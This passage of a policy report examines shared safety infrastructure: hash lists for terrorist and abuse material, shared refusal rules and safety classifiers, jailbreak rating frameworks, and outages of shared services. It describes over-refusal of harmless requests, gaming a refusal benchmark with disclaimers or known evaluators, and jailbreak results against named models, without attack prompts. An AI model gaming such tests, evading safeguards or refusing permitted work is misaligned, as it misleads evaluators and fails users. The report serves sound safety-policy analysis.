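Better evidence comes from a 2022 review, in which GIFCT asked several members to check random samples of hashes they had contributed. The members reported no significant quality errors, but found a very small number of wrong labels and even fewer entries that didn't belong. Errors were slightly more common among hashes with feedback from other members, so the feedback seems to identify some of the weaker entries. But the members were checking their own contributions, and GIFCT couldn't verify their findings because it had no access to the original content.

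The 2% is best understood as the share of entries with a recorded second opinion. The low figure is a modest concern for subscribers that review their own matches, but those that remove matches automatically rely on one other company's judgment for nearly everything they delete.

### Removing an entry

The member that added a hash can remove it, and other members see the change the next time they access the database. Members remove hashes after checking their own entries or receiving feedback from another company. They may also reconsider an entry when terrorist groups start or stop using the content.

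A contributor can review an entry properly only while it still has the original file. Companies usually keep removed content for a limited time, partly in case the user appeals, and then delete it to comply with privacy laws. After that, the contributor has only a hash and some labels, and can't tell from them whether the original was an execution video or a news report about one. GIFCT can't supply the original because it doesn't store members' files.

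GIFCT's general policy is to keep hashes even when the contributor no longer has the original content, since they can still catch the same content if someone uploads it again. But some contributors remove them to be safe. In 2022, after feedback showed that a member had added hashes of a harmless music video, the member reviewed related entries and removed those whose originals it no longer had, though some of them may well have been correct.

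If someone uploads the same file again, a reviewer can see the content again, but the upload may go to a different company from the one that contributed the hash. The company that receives it can leave feedback but has to rely on the contributor to act on it. If the contributor has left GIFCT, as X did in 2025, it is probably no longer reviewing its old entries.

### Hash lists of child sexual abuse material

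NCMEC's list is about five times as large as GIFCT's. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 online services. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding it. Companies also contribute hashes, and Google had supplied about 2.6 million by early 2025. Using the list is voluntary, and the 78 services are a small fraction of those registered to report to the CyberTipline.

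The Internet Watch Foundation, based in Britain, assesses reports. It added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

Terrorism lists are smaller than child abuse lists partly because their entries are harder to judge. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* points out that context often determines whether terrorist content breaks a law or a platform's rules. An image of child abuse, by contrast, is illegal in most countries whoever posts it, so a hotline's decision is useful to almost every subscriber.

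NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a separate service for people who fear that explicit images of them from before they turned 18 may spread online. In 2025 people used it to seek the removal of more than 273,000 images and videos. The person's own device computes the hash, so the file never reaches NCMEC. This protects the person's privacy well, but it means NCMEC's analysts can't review these files as they do for the main list.

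### Who may hold the originals

The law gives hotlines and police much more access to abuse material than AI developers have. Kale and colleagues set out the differences, mainly from an American perspective:

| | Hold the originals | Use the hashes | Train software on the originals | Generate new material for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Generally no | Yes | Generally no | No |
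| Hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers have narrow exceptions. For example, they may in certain cases train a detector on numerical data from images found on their own services. For wider access, they must partner with a hotline or the police.

These limits protect victims, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the lists. A researcher who obtained the hashes would learn almost nothing from them, and looking for the matching images would be a crime. The public can see totals and NCMEC's description of its review process. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion wanted more than totals, including information on how operators handle errors. Hotlines can already give other institutions limited, secure access to originals for building detection tools, and a similar arrangement could let an auditor inspect a sample.

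GIFCT's database is also closed to governments, researchers and non-member companies, but for a different reason. Its rules restrict access to members that have signed an information-sharing agreement. Even if GIFCT gave an auditor the hashes, the auditor would still need the contributors to supply whatever originals they had kept.

### How AI developers use the hashes

A developer can hash every image in a training set and remove those whose hashes are on a shared list. This is worth doing because developers often collect training images from the web with little cleaning, and researchers have found abuse material in datasets used to train popular models. Developers can also exclude websites known to host abuse material and run classifiers to find images that no hotline has hashed.

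The same method works on uploads. If a user submits a picture for a model to edit or describe, the company can hash it and compare the hash with the list before the model processes the picture.

Hash matching is less suited to model outputs. A developer can hash each image its model generates, but a match would normally require the model to reproduce a known picture almost exactly. Kale and colleagues describe safety classifiers, not hashes, as the tool that providers of closed models use to catch harmful requests and outputs.

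AI companies' use of GIFCT's database is less clear. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, and GIFCT counts five artificial intelligence services among its members' products, but it doesn't name Anthropic among the companies that use the database or are preparing to. GIFCT says those companies deal mainly with content that users post, so the database may be less useful to a chatbot developer.

### Why matching misses new images

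Hash lists are good at catching repeated files, and abuse material circulates for years. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, 52% were duplicates, as were 72% of the videos. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Once an analyst has reviewed and hashed an image, subscribers can catch later copies without anyone having to review them from scratch.

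The perceptual hash of a newly generated image will usually be far from every entry in the blocklist, even if the scene closely resembles one in a known photograph, because the algorithm compares patterns of light and dark rather than what they depict. Loosening the match threshold would not help much, because a threshold loose enough to catch these images would also match huge numbers of ordinary photographs.

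Hotlines can add AI-generated images to blocklists after finding them. NCMEC has categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023, and hashes of such files can stop people from reposting them. But a user with a suitable model can make a new image in seconds, while NCMEC's process requires three human reviews.

Removing every match from the training data doesn't solve the problem either, since models can combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blond people in glasses, and the models could still produce that combination. A model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children might combine those in the same way. Developers can't legally test most models for this directly, so they use harmless substitutes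 or avoid the test.

### The four layers a subscriber depends on

A company that subscribes to a hash list relies on at least four things, and each can fail while the others keep working.

| Layer | Examples | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing algorithm | PDQ, PhotoDNA, TMK | The subscriber cannot compare new files with entries in that format |
| Database | GIFCT's and NCMEC's lists | Any saved copy still works, but additions and removals stop arriving |
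| Legal right to hold originals | NCMEC, Internet Watch Foundation | Existing hashes still match, but the hotline cannot review files or hash new ones |
| Matching software | Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, PhotoDNA Cloud Service | Checks stop even if the list is intact |

A PhotoDNA hash cannot be converted into a PDQ hash, so replacing one algorithm with the other requires running the new one on the original files. NCMEC could do this for abuse images it still holds, but a GIFCT member that has deleted a video could not. In 2022 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, started a project to make video hashes usable across different systems, according to its *Harnessing the Power of Industry Collaboration*.

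Access to the database depends on its operator as well as its servers. GIFCT can suspend or end a member's access for breaking its code of conduct, although the public version leaves out the detailed standards of use (GIFCT, 2022). A saved copy would help a member who lost access, but operators have reason to discourage copying. The Global Network Initiative's summary suggests preventing bulk downloads as a safeguard against misuse. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also leave subscribers without a saved copy to use during an outage.

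Losing the legal authority to hold originals would cause trouble more slowly. The list would still produce matches, perhaps for years, while falling further behind the material in circulation.

Matching software can also be a single point of failure, even for a company that uses more than one list. If a company subscribes to lists from both NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation but sends every image through one hosted matching service, an outage at that service stops checks against both lists. Microsoft hosts PhotoDNA Cloud Service, while companies can run Meta's open-source Hasher-Matcher-Actioner on their own servers.

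## Shared refusal rules and shared safety classifiers

Hash lists work because someone has already judged each file. When a user asks a chatbot how nerve agents work, there is usually no earlier judgement to look up, so the developer needs a general rule about what the model should answer. Developers write most of these rules themselves, but many also adopt other people's judgements about what to refuse by using shared training data, tests or classifiers.

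### Four ways a common rule reaches a model

The most direct way for companies to share refusal rules is through training data. A refusal data set contains requests labeled to show which ones a model should refuse. A developer trains a model on thousands of these examples, and the model then applies the pattern to requests it has never seen. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers commonly use WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic data set. If harmless questions about pesticides were labeled as dangerous in such a data set, several companies' models could learn the same mistake. Models already trained on the data set would keep working if it were deleted, but they would also keep the mistake until each company retrained its model on a corrected version.

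Test sets influence models less directly. A developer that wants a good score on a refusal test will adjust its model until it gets one, even without training on the test's prompts.

Shared refusal rules and shared safety classifiers are usually based on a *hazard taxonomy*, a written list of harms that defines what a model may and may not say about each. People use taxonomies to label training data, write test prompts and build classifiers, so one bad definition can affect the same model in several ways.

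Safety classifiers screen a user's request before the main model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it. An outage matters most for classifiers because a product needs its classifier every time someone sends a message, whereas it can do without the training data, the test or the taxonomy for months.

The same tool can also serve at several of these points. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used Google's toxicity scorer to label data, filter training text and grade the resulting models, so models got better grades for reproducing the scorer's errors.

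### How AILuminate grades refusals

AILuminate is probably the nearest thing to an industry-wide refusal test. MLCommons, a non-profit with academics and companies on its board, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. The test covers 12 hazards, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and specialised advice. Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. Developers can practise on one set of 12,000, while MLCommons keeps another 12,000 confidential for the official grade.

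The taxonomy sets rules for answers, not for questions. A chatbot may describe biological weapons, for example, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse making one. It may share common knowledge that is too general to act on, but it may not assemble available information into a plan of action. The rule for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice is cruder, because advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, whether or not it is correct. This gives every developer that wants a good grade a reason to add a disclaimer to every answer about tax.

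Ghosh and colleagues took some care not to rely on one classifier. Several AI evaluators judge each answer together, because a single company's evaluator might favour that company's models. MLCommons doesn't say which evaluators it uses. A developer that knew could filter its product's answers through the same evaluators and get a perfect score even if some of the answers were still unsafe.

MLCommons sets every chatbot grade except the top one relative to the same reference system. A chatbot is rated "Good", for example, if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as that system, so a different reference system would move many companies' grades at once. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed target of fewer than 0.1% violating answers.

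AILuminate also counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused all 12,000 prompts would get the top grade even though it would be useless. *FORTRESS* (2025) tests models on 500 prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version to show whether a model can tell the two apart or is just refusing the subject.

AILuminate's official grade is also based on single questions and answers. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use, where a conversation develops over many turns.

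### The Frontier Model Forum's unpublished guidance

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have guidance and test data on dual-use prompts that came out of their exchange. The Forum said in February 2026 that it aimed to share more about this work later in the year. By the end of July, its *Publications* page listed neither the guidance nor the test data.

The Forum may have good reasons to keep the guidance and data private, but outsiders can't tell whether the guidance sets out broad principles or gives a verdict on each prompt. They also can't tell whether members only test on the data or train on it too. If all six trained on the same verdicts, they would in effect share a refusal list.

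### Hosted classifiers and downloadable ones

A small developer with no guidance of its own can send its users' messages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free hosted classifier. For each message, the endpoint returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence. The developer decides how to use these results. For example, it might block every message that scores above 0.8 for violence and send the other flagged messages to a reviewer.

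OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its safety classifier and warns that policies built on the classifier's scores may need recalibration. If a developer blocks messages that score above 0.8, a message that scored 0.82 in spring could score 0.75 in autumn and get through, although neither the message nor the developer's rule has changed.

OpenAI can also retire a classifier. According to its *Deprecations* page, it announced the end of its older text-moderation models in April 2025 and shut them down that October. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It recommended its own newer classifier as the replacement, which made switching easier but left developers as dependent on OpenAI as before.

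Some moderation failures are easy to miss. When a developer requests a model's answer and its moderation scores together, the moderation step can fail while the model still writes its answer. The developer may then get an error in place of the scores, and software that ignores the error will let the answer through unchecked. Seven of the 13 moderation categories work only on text, so an image sent by itself scores 0 for hate or harassment whatever it shows.

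The alternative is to download a classifier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, which companies can use under a permissive licence. A company writes its own policy in plain language and gives it to the model along with the text to check. The model returns a label and its reasoning. Using the same model, a games forum could allow talk of shooting people while a school's homework helper flags it.

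*A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, from ROOST, a non-profit that worked on the release, calls this model a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". The claim holds up well for outages and withdrawals, because companies run the model on their own machines and OpenAI doesn't serve it. But if someone finds a serious flaw, nobody can recall the copies.

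Downloaded models also become outdated. A company can partly make up for this by updating the policy, for example by adding a new drug's name the day it appears. But the model may still not recognise slang that became common after its training.

| | Hosted classifier | Downloaded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Who defines the categories | The owner | The company that uses it |
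| If the owner shuts it down | Checks stop | Existing copies keep working |
| If the owner fixes a flaw | All users get the fix at once | Each company must install the fix |
| If the owner makes a bad update | All users get the error at once | Companies can keep the old version |

Accuracy is a further limit. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test of several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. According to TechInformed, classifiers trained on large labelled data sets can still do better on some complex risks, and cost and delay can make running the model on every message impractical.

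Companies that write different policies for the same downloaded model may still share its errors. For example, if the model misclassifies a dialect as abuse, it will probably do so under many policies. The policies might also become more alike, because ROOST intends to offer templates and a start-up without policy staff will be tempted to use one unchanged.

### Why a refusal list is harder to share than a hash list

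An image of child abuse is illegal whoever uploads it. A question about a software flaw might come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it, and both might use the same words. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes to deal with this:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits, are routine for professional testers but dangerous in the wrong hands.
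- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, tend to help defenders.
- **Benign uses** include debugging and installing patches.

For the high-risk class, the right answer depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, which a list of questions doesn't record. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. The right answer to a request therefore differs even between two products of one company, let alone between competitors.

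What Fable should refuse also changes over time. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Once several of those models can find a particular flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable find and fix it too. A refusal list would need revising each time a competitor released a better model.

A stolen list of the exact questions that biologists consider most dangerous could help someone plan a weapon, even without the answers, whereas a stolen list of hashes is of little use to someone looking for abuse material. Hashing the questions would hide them, but each hash would match only one of the thousands of ways to ask the same thing. Developers therefore share classifiers and training examples, which generalise to new wordings, more readily than lists.

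Companies also disagree about what counts as harm. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* focused on harms that almost everyone recognises, because definitions vary with a product's purpose. That was sensible for a test, but it left out the disputed cases where developers would most like guidance. Scale retired the test in January 2025.

### When every company refuses the same person

Suppose three developers' chatbots each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse the same harmless request 8 times in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). If they all use one rule, they will make the same mistakes, and all three will refuse 20,000 harmless requests in a million. The average user gets as many wrong refusals in both cases, but under the shared rule, a nurse who can't get an answer about a lethal dose from one chatbot can't get it from the others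 either.

Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan model it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use a common algorithm or its own, less accurate evaluator. They prove that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two together hire worse candidates than if both had used their own evaluators. With a shared ranking, the second firm to choose gets no independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

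As in hiring, a second opinion on whether to refuse can be worth more than a modest gain in accuracy. The proof doesn't apply directly to refusals, though, because any number of chatbots can answer the same question, whereas two firms can't hire the same person.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. Sharing training data reliably made failures coincide more. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. If this also holds for refusals, a common training set could be a bigger concern than a common guard model that each company runs with its own policy.

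Current models don't all follow the same refusal rule. *FORTRESS* found that they balance safety and usefulness very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low average risk score, 14.09 out of 100, but refused harmless prompts more often than any other model tested. These averages don't measure monoculture, though. A lenient model may refuse few harmless requests, but a strict one may refuse all of those too, leaving the users who sent them without help from either model. Researchers could measure this overlap by sending the harmless half of FORTRESS to several models and counting the prompts that all of them refuse.

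### The attacker who shops around

By the same arithmetic, a shared rule is better when the request is dangerous. If three developers each wrongly answer 2% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries all three has a 5.9% chance of getting an answer from at least one (1 − 0.98³). If they share a rule, the chance stays at 2%. Differences between developers help both the nurse and the attacker, since each needs only one developer to answer.

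The real differences between developers are much larger than in this example. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results:

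| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, so the two models that resisted them might still fail against new ones. But an attacker doesn't need new ones while breaking Grok's safeguards costs $58. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum hasn't closed the gap, either. xAI, which makes Grok, isn't a member, but Google is a founding member.

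An attacker who finds a mistake in a shared rule can use it at every company that relies on the rule, and the arithmetic doesn't account for this. With separate safeguards, the attacker would at least have to start again at each company.

FAR.AI's proposal avoids much of this problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimal standard for safeguards, built from defences that other developers already use. The standard specifies attacks that a model should withstand, so companies can meet it with different classifiers and stricter or looser rules on everything else. This seems better than a common refusal list because it strengthens the weakest company's defences, which attackers would target, and leaves the nurse some chance of getting a different answer from another model. Identical rules are easiest to defend for a few subjects, such as making nerve agents, where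 one wrong answer could do far more harm than many wrong refusals.

### Rating jailbreaks on a common scale

Developers also need to agree on how serious a failure is. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on Fable and Mythos. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

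Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable already had an unusually large *safety margin*, a range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. An older model, Opus 4.8, handles the requests that Fable blocks. If every developer adopted the same margin without such a fallback, some ordinary debugging questions might go unanswered everywhere.

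When the controls ended, Anthropic called for a shared framework for rating jailbreaks and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Other developers had reason to be interested. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request, reportedly over similar concerns.

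Anthropic's early draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different attacks does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the first answer scores zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Amazon's finding would have scored at or near the bottom, by Anthropic's account of the tests. This may well be right, but Anthropic designed the scale after the incident and had an obvious interest in the result. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes the broader complaint in its title.

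Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools also makes every company's ratings depend on the least careful company. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable adds less to what an attacker can already do, so the jailbreak's score falls. The lower score is correct as a measure of added risk. But if companies used the score to decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, one poorly safeguarded model could give all of them a reason to fix jailbreaks more slowly.

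In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which grades four very similar dimensions from 0 to 3 and also uses a moving baseline. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls the likeness to Anthropic's draft striking but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum says that a jailbreak rated zero is not necessarily harmless, and that companies should still handle it under their ordinary policies. It is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

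## What happens when a shared service fails, changes or is withdrawn

When a platform checks an upload against a shared list, its software queries the list and waits for a response, usually for a few seconds at most. If the query times out, the software can check a saved copy of the list, fail open and accept the upload, or fail closed and reject it. Engineers often set this behavior when they first write the software, sometimes by accident. For example, a program that checks only for a "match" response will handle a timeout the same way as "no match".

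### What each response costs

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 images a day, ten of which are on a list of known abuse material, and the list's server is down for six hours. About 25,000 images arrive during the outage. If the platform accepts them unchecked (fails open), it lets through two or three abuse images. Rejecting them all (failing closed) stops those images but also blocks nearly 25,000 harmless ones.

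If a shared list of abuse images went offline, a copy saved the night before would probably still catch nearly all of the images on it. The Internet Watch Foundation added roughly 870 entries a day to its list in 2025, so a day-old copy would lack about that many. At that rate, a three-month-old copy would lack nearly 80,000.

A platform with no copy has to weigh two kinds of damage. If *p* is the share of uploads that are harmful, *H* the damage from letting one of them through and *C* the cost of rejecting a harmless one, failing closed does less damage when

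*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

In the example *p* is 0.0001, so failing closed is better only if accepting one abuse image does about 10,000 times as much harm as rejecting one holiday photo. Many people would accept that ratio, at least if users can try again in the evening. For a comment filter on a site where one comment in 20 is abusive, the ratio only has to exceed 19. But an insult does much less harm than an abuse image, so the site might still prefer to fail open.

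The formula holds only if *p* stays at its usual value, but *p* may change if attackers know about the outage, and they may even cause it. Anyone who can overload the list's server can get past every subscriber's checks if subscribers fail open, or stop uploads on all their platforms if they fail closed.

When a list is unavailable, a mail server can compromise by telling the sender to try again later, and a platform can hold an image unpublished until the list is back. A platform can also accept files, record which ones it didn't check, and check them later. Checking later works for stored images but not for a chatbot's answer, which the user will already have read. A chatbot developer therefore has more reason to fail closed, at least on subjects such as weapons, where one bad answer could do great harm.

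### The email blocklist that blocked everything

Mail administrators have long dealt with shared lists that fail, change or are withdrawn. In 1997 two engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of internet addresses that had sent them spam. They soon distributed it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find websites, and others copied the design. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes how it works. When a message arrives from the address 192.0.2.99, the receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the list's domain name and looks up the result in the DNS. If it finds a record, the sender is on the list and the server usually rejects the message. If it finds none, the server tries its next list, and it accepts the message if no list has a record.

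The Open Relay Database (ORDB) was one of these lists. According to *Status of relays.ordb.org* (2007), Thomas Jensen created it in 2001 to catch open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages for anyone, including spammers. ORDB announced its closure on December 18, 2006, and shut down the same day. Queries then timed out, but the filter maker Vamsoft noted in *ORDB started to block everything* (2008) that many administrators forgot to remove ORDB from their spam filters. Their mail kept arriving, so they had little reason to check their filter settings.

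On March 25, 2008, ORDB's servers began answering queries again and reported every address as listed. *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) reported the next day that mail servers still using ORDB had immediately blocked all incoming mail. The senders received the error messages, and some thought ORDB had listed them personally. The change was deliberate. *Help, we're listed on ORDB!* (2008) explains that operators of dead lists do this to stop the queries their servers still receive.

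The forgetful subscribers had therefore failed open for 15 months and then failed closed overnight, although they had chosen neither. The second failure was more painful but much shorter, because people notice missing mail. Siles' own provider fixed the problem within a day.

Levine's document, which came out two years later, includes a simple test that would have caught both failures. Every list must contain the address 127.0.0.2 and must not contain 127.0.0.1. Both addresses refer to a computer's own internal connection, so neither can belong to a real spammer. Subscribers' software should look them up from time to time:

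| 127.0.0.2 | 127.0.0.1 | Likely state of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Not listed | Working |
| Not listed, or no answer | Not listed, or no answer | Empty or offline |
| Listed | Listed | Blocking everything |

The test also covers a case Levine mentions, in which someone registered the abandoned domain name of a defunct blocklist and set it to answer every query with the address of a web server. Subscribers' software could have treated each answer as a listing.

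A hash list could be tested with two harmless pictures, one that must match and one that must not. This would detect a list that is empty, unreachable or matching everything, but not a single wrong entry among millions.

Saved copies also help with email. Organisations that use a blocklist heavily usually keep a private mirror of it, according to Levine. But a list of addresses seen sending spam may change every few minutes, so a mirror that stops updating goes out of date much faster than a copy of a hash list. For the same reason, each lookup result comes with an expiry time, after which the subscriber must discard it.

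### CrowdStrike and the case for staged updates

A local copy gives no protection if the update itself is faulty. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends the sensors small files that describe new attack techniques, much as a blocklist operator sends new entries. It sent one of these files at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file put more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

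The error behind the July crash dated from February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. The first few files of this type accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The July file was the first to require a specific value in that field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it went past the end of its data in memory and crashed Windows.

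CrowdStrike had tested the rule type and run the new file through an automatic checker. But the tests accepted anything in the last field, and the checker was designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values. Several earlier updates had worked, which must have made the system look safer than it was. By July 29, about 99% of sensors were back online, which was within the normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small test group first and then to larger and larger groups, pausing after each step to check for crashes or a jump in false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers in July 2024, it might have crashed about 80,000 of them instead of 8 million.

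Staging delays updates, and some are urgent. After a livestreamed attack, platforms want the video's hash within minutes. An operator could still send urgent entries to a few subscribers several minutes before the rest. This would catch a crash, though probably not an entry that wrongly matches a news photograph, which might take days of complaints to find. Staging only software changes and sending new entries to everyone at once would be less safe. CrowdStrike describes the July file as configuration data, not code, so this rule would not have staged it.

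### Perspective API

An update can also change a service's answers without breaking anything. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues say it succeeded partly because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Researchers also used it because others did, which made their results comparable.

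Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not keep the old version and had no log of what had changed. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group, where it said it could not cover all of them.

In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them offensively. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 newly counted as toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by a net 49%. Rescoring a separate benchmark changed the ranking of the 37 language models in it.

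The new scores may well have been more accurate. But a developer who compared this year's model with last year's published score could have seen an improvement that came entirely from the change in Perspective's scoring. A website's moderation could also have become more lenient without anyone there deciding to change it.

#### The review of 241 papers

Hartmann and colleagues studied how much researchers had come to depend on Perspective. They searched three academic databases and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they obtained the full text of 397 and kept the 229 that used or studied Perspective. They found 12 more through citations. The first author classified the papers by hand, using passages that mentioned Perspective. The team then checked these classifications with a language model. Its classifications matched the author's 97% of the time on whether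 to include a paper, but only 80% of the time on how the paper used Perspective. The first author reviewed every disagreement and changed three labels.

| How the paper used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other detectors | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

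Of the 241 papers, 140 relied on Perspective to produce measurements or filter data. Some of these used its toxicity score to study things it measured badly, such as hate speech or political incivility. On tweets by members of Congress, its best F1 score against human judgments of incivility was 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

Users could also find biases in Perspective but couldn't explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data or what instructions the labellers followed. For example, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

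The review is good evidence of dependence, but it doesn't count how many of the 140 papers reached a wrong conclusion. The evidence of errors comes from separate studies of particular data sets. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

#### The closure

Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service.

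To preserve some of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public data sets through it between May and August 2026 and published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can compare a new classifier's scores with these. But the archive has no scores for comments written later, and it captures the service only as it was in those months. Since Perspective has no public version numbers, they recorded the time of each query instead.

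Detoxify, the most popular open substitute, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages. Switching to OpenAI's moderation endpoint would again leave users dependent on one company. Hartmann and colleagues asked Jigsaw to release its models and labelling instructions or hand the project to a group that could maintain it, and they drew up ten requirements for a successor. Meta made such a handover in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to MLCommons instead of shutting it down.

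### The CVE contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, the vulnerability catalogue that most of the security industry uses, came much closer to a sudden stop. It gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, is CVE-2014-0160, so software makers, security scanners and government warnings can all use the same name for it. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than 450 organisations can assign identifiers, but the central service depends on that one contract.

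On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its CVE program contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months amid alarm* reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and would now end on March 16, 2026.

CISA later disputed that money had been the problem. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman called it a "contract administration issue" that the agency resolved before the contract lapsed. That seems to conflict with a statement by a MITRE vice president, who had thanked the government for finding "incremental funding". Either way, a company that relied on the catalogue had one day to prepare.

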